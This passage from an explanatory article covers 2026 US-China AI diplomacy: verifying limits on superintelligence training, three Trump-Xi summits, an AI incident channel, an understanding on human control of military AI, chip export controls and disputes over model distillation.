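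It would be harder to tell what the chips were doing. A data centre might be serving customers, which a treaty would probably allow, or training a banned model. The problem was similar at Votkinsk, but an X-ray can't show what a chip is computing. Inspectors could look at patterns of power use and data traffic. They could also require companies to keep records of each training run, then rerun a random part of it to check the records. Companies and governments would worry about inspectors stealing secrets, and no two rival countries have tried anything like this.

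Better training methods would gradually weaken any limit based on chips. If developers needed half as many chips each year to reach the same result, after three years they could train a banned model with an eighth of the hardware, possibly in a data centre small enough that they wouldn't have to declare it. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, so inspectors would need access there too.

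Inspectors therefore have a fair chance of catching a huge training run but would probably miss a small one, so a treaty could be useful for as long as superintelligence needed enormous data centres. Sun thinks verification problems and mistrust make openness about strategic weapons unlikely soon, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects. A limit on superintelligence would probably be a sensitive subject.

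### From Beijing to Shenzhen

On 11 May, two days before Trump's visit to Beijing began, Sanders asked him and Xi for three things, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published:

1. Let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour.
2. Ensure that AI models are "safe and effective".
3. Make progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence.

Trump and Xi met three times between then and the end of November:

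| Meeting | What came out of it on AI | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A plan for a government dialogue | What the dialogue was for |
| Washington, September | A formal dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and what happens next |
| Shenzhen, November | An understanding that people should be involved in military decisions | How it would work |

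After Beijing, the two governments described the planned dialogue differently (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). People's Daily used the occasion to complain about American controls on chips and cloud computing, calling them attempts to "weaponise" AI.

The talks continued in September, when American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. Before the leaders met, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) read this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, though taken literally it would mean a pause.

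The summit produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the agreement seventh of eight.

The two governments used different names for their dialogue on AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use this term for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American title does not mean that the governments were discussing the kind of system Sanders wanted to ban.

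In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not mention this. The governments had also not said who would staff the incident channel, what counted as a serious incident or what either side should do after an alert. A warning could make things worse if the country receiving it mistook an accident for an attack.

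The 2026 break-ins show why definitions matter, since nobody outside the two governments can say whether OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have required a call to Beijing. Governments may also be slow to report an embarrassing accident to a rival. Still, the channel could provide some of the assurance that the game requires, because a country that reports its own accidents gives its rival a reason to believe it takes the danger seriously.

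Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent announced the most specific result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that this had nothing to do with competition. That may be true, and it is probably why they could agree. Both governments want to prevent a machine from starting a war, and they can do so without giving up any research. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

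Sanders therefore got little of what he asked for. The military understanding is a kind of red line, but it concerns how people use AI, not what an AI might do against their wishes. An exchange of testing methods, if it happens, would help with his second request. There has been no visible progress towards a treaty. Trump and Xi expected to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

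These are small steps, but they are more than Washington had taken with Beijing in the previous year and a half. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September agreements mainly for creating working groups that could stop disputes from getting worse. Thorbecke's aim in her column on a safety deal is similarly modest. She wants each side to understand enough about the other's fears, and how it is responding to them, that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness.

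### Chips and copied models

The two governments went on competing while they talked. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new controls cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that this remote access "has been curtailed", AsiaOne reported.

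Such controls could help or hurt the chances of an agreement. Salib wants the United States to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that slows both countries. Chip controls are an obvious way to do this, since they make racing less attractive to China. But an account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. If Beijing believes that, each new control makes American talk of safety less credible. Thorbecke would keep the two subjects separate rather than trade chip access for promises on AI safety.

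American leverage is also uneven. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was the best China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. In May, specialists told DigiChina that Beijing was holding up purchases because it did not want to depend on American technology. Overseas data centres may matter more, because Chinese companies can use the chips there without importing them.

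The other dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

The case for racing depends a good deal on how much distillation helps Chinese developers. If they relied on it heavily, an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, and racing ahead would only give them better ones. The United States would lose more of its lead by pausing alone if Chinese companies could do nearly as well without distillation.
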